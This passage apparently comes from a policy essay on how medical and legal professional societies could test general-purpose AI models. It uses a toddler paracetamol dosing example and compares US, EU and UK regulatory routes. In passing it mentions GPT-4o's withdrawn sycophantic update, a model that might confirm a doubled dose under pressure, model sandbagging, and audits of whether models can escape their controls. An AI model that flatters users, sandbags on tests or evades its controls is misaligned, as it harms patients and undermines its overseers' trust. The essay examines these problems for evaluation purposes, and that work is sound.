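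The 30% in this calculation may not hold for medical records. The evaluator may have got it from invoices and business reports, and the model might treat a strange dose as suspicious more often than a strange price. The college should repeat the test on perhaps 100 medical records before relying on the figure.

Pressure from users can cause the same sort of problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too eager to agree. Results from OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was off. A dosing test in which the doctor never suggests an answer would probably have missed this too, but if the doctor had proposed double the right dose and asked for confirmation, the model might have agreed.

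Now suppose the college's evidence is missing. The general evaluator finds the model honest, resistant to pressure and consistent. A doctor asks about paracetamol for a toddler who weighs 12 kilograms, or about 26 pounds. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, one dose is 180 milligrams. If the record lists only "weight 26" and the model always assumes kilograms, it gives 390 milligrams. Repeated several times a day, that dose could damage the child's liver. The general tests miss the error because the model isn't lying and gives the same answer every time. Only someone who knows how surgeries record weights would think to test for it.

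Even a complete case of this kind covers only what the chatbot says. A trial in which doctors work with and without the product could test whether they notice the remaining mistakes.

### Official routes in the United States

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, a job that suits professional societies well. NIST was to launch efforts in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, bring together public, private and academic groups, speed up national standards for AI, and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. In December 2025, NIST announced $20 million for two centres with the nonprofit MITRE, one on manufacturing and one on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST does not appear to have since produced a widely known standard test of medical, legal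 or engineering advice.

Attention has shifted to the most advanced models. Roll Call (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order around the start of June to set up voluntary federal reviews of them. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Auditors who check whether a model can escape its controls are unlikely to have specialists such as paediatricians on their teams.

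*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would go further. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations to check AI companies. MONITOR would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

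Hashim and colleagues describe no role for professional bodies in any of the three. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which announced the SAFE AI outline, doesn't describe one either. A society might still take part by lending experts to the verification organisations or applying to become one, though it might not find the work very useful. According to the American Action Forum, the June draft that preceded FRONTIER would have had these organisations review whether companies followed their own safety frameworks and managed catastrophic risks adequately. A company could therefore pass even if its framework didn't mention children's doses.

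State law may offer societies more than federal law does. The Foundation for American Innovation says the July version of FRONTIER generally left the states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. States also license doctors, lawyers and engineers. A state board could therefore act without waiting for Congress and tell its licensees to consult a society's test results.

### Official routes in Europe

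Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that this reporting duty depends entirely on what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, so a fatal dosing error could qualify. Developers can only report incidents they hear about, so a professional society with an incident scheme could help by passing on the reports it receives.

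The second set applies to high-risk uses, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency and helping judges research and apply the law. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that set up a general-purpose chatbot to sort emergency patients could take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's maker, while a solicitor who asked the same chatbot about a lease would fall outside the high-risk rules. Societies can influence the technical standards behind these duties by sending experts to their national standards bodies.

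Britain has no general AI law. Its medicines regulator runs the AI Airlock, where companies test AI medical devices under supervision, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare. Clinicians can contribute to both, but mainly on products that count as medical devices.

No professional society seems to have announced an agreement to test general-purpose models with either the AI Security Institute or CAISI. The nearest thing is NIST's AI consortium, which began in 2024 with more than 200 organisations, including IEEE. Members sign a research agreement with NIST, and a college or bar association could copy that form of contract.

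### Three ways to share the work

In the first design, societies supply test modules to a central evaluator. The college would hand over its cases, its severity scale and a list of doctors who can mark answers, and the AI Security Institute or CAISI would run the module alongside its own tests before a model's release. Small societies could take part without hiring an engineer. The results from the two layers of the dosing case would also be easy to combine, because both would come from the same version of the model.

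The central evaluator might not have time to run the societies' tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for CAISI to test models before release would bind only as far as the agency's capacity allowed. It adds that with roughly five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. That is plausible for weapons tests. But if ten professions each wanted the 12 tests a year in the earlier budget, the evaluator would have 120 more to run, and it would probably cut those first when it was short of staff. It would also often test the bare model rather than the product that doctors use.

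Members would also have to trust the central evaluator. PBS News reported in November that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A doctor might reasonably wonder whether the centre would publish a bad score for a favoured company.

In the second design, each society runs and publishes its own tests using common methods. The societies would agree on how to name versions, check a model judge against experts, calculate upper bounds and report refusals, so that readers could compare results from pharmacy with results from law. A society could start immediately with products anyone can buy, and no official could stop it from publishing. The weaknesses are cost and the conflicts of interest of members who may lose work. Societies would also know little about sandbagging or test-taking behaviour unless a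 general evaluator shared its findings with them.

In the third design, a central body licenses testers for each sector. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI rely entirely on companies' own tests or on outside testers the companies choose. Government institutes and academics also test models, so "entirely" is too strong, but a tester whose next contract depends on the company has a reason to be lenient. Funding from a central pool would remove much of that pressure, and a regulator could rely on a licensed tester's result more easily than on a volunteer committee's.

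Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that backs FRONTIER, argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes," in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Competition could lower the price of testing, but it could also reward the most lenient verifier if companies choose their own. Accountability for outcomes is meant to prevent that, and it would work better for radiology software, which a registry can track, than for a chatbot. Hardly any societies test general-purpose models today, so a licence would mostly add a fee and a delay.

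The second design is therefore the best place to start. Modules for a central evaluator should be added where harm could be severe and members can't wait for results after release. Licensing will make more sense once there are so many testers that buyers struggle to tell good ones from bad.

Some people would not give the job to any of these bodies. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that in March 2026 the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and favoured existing sector agencies and industry-led standards. Regulators, unlike colleges, can demand evidence and order a product off the market. Hospitals and firms know their own patients, clients and software, which matters if, as Wang and colleagues argue, harm depends on the setting.

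Doctors' use of ChatGPT mostly falls outside medicines regulators' powers, and leaving the tests to workplaces would be wasteful. England has more than 6,000 family doctors' practices. If each ran the college's 299 dosing cases, they would collect about 1.8 million answers, when one careful test could give them all roughly the same information. A practice would do better to spend an afternoon checking its own records for weights without units, such as "weight 26".
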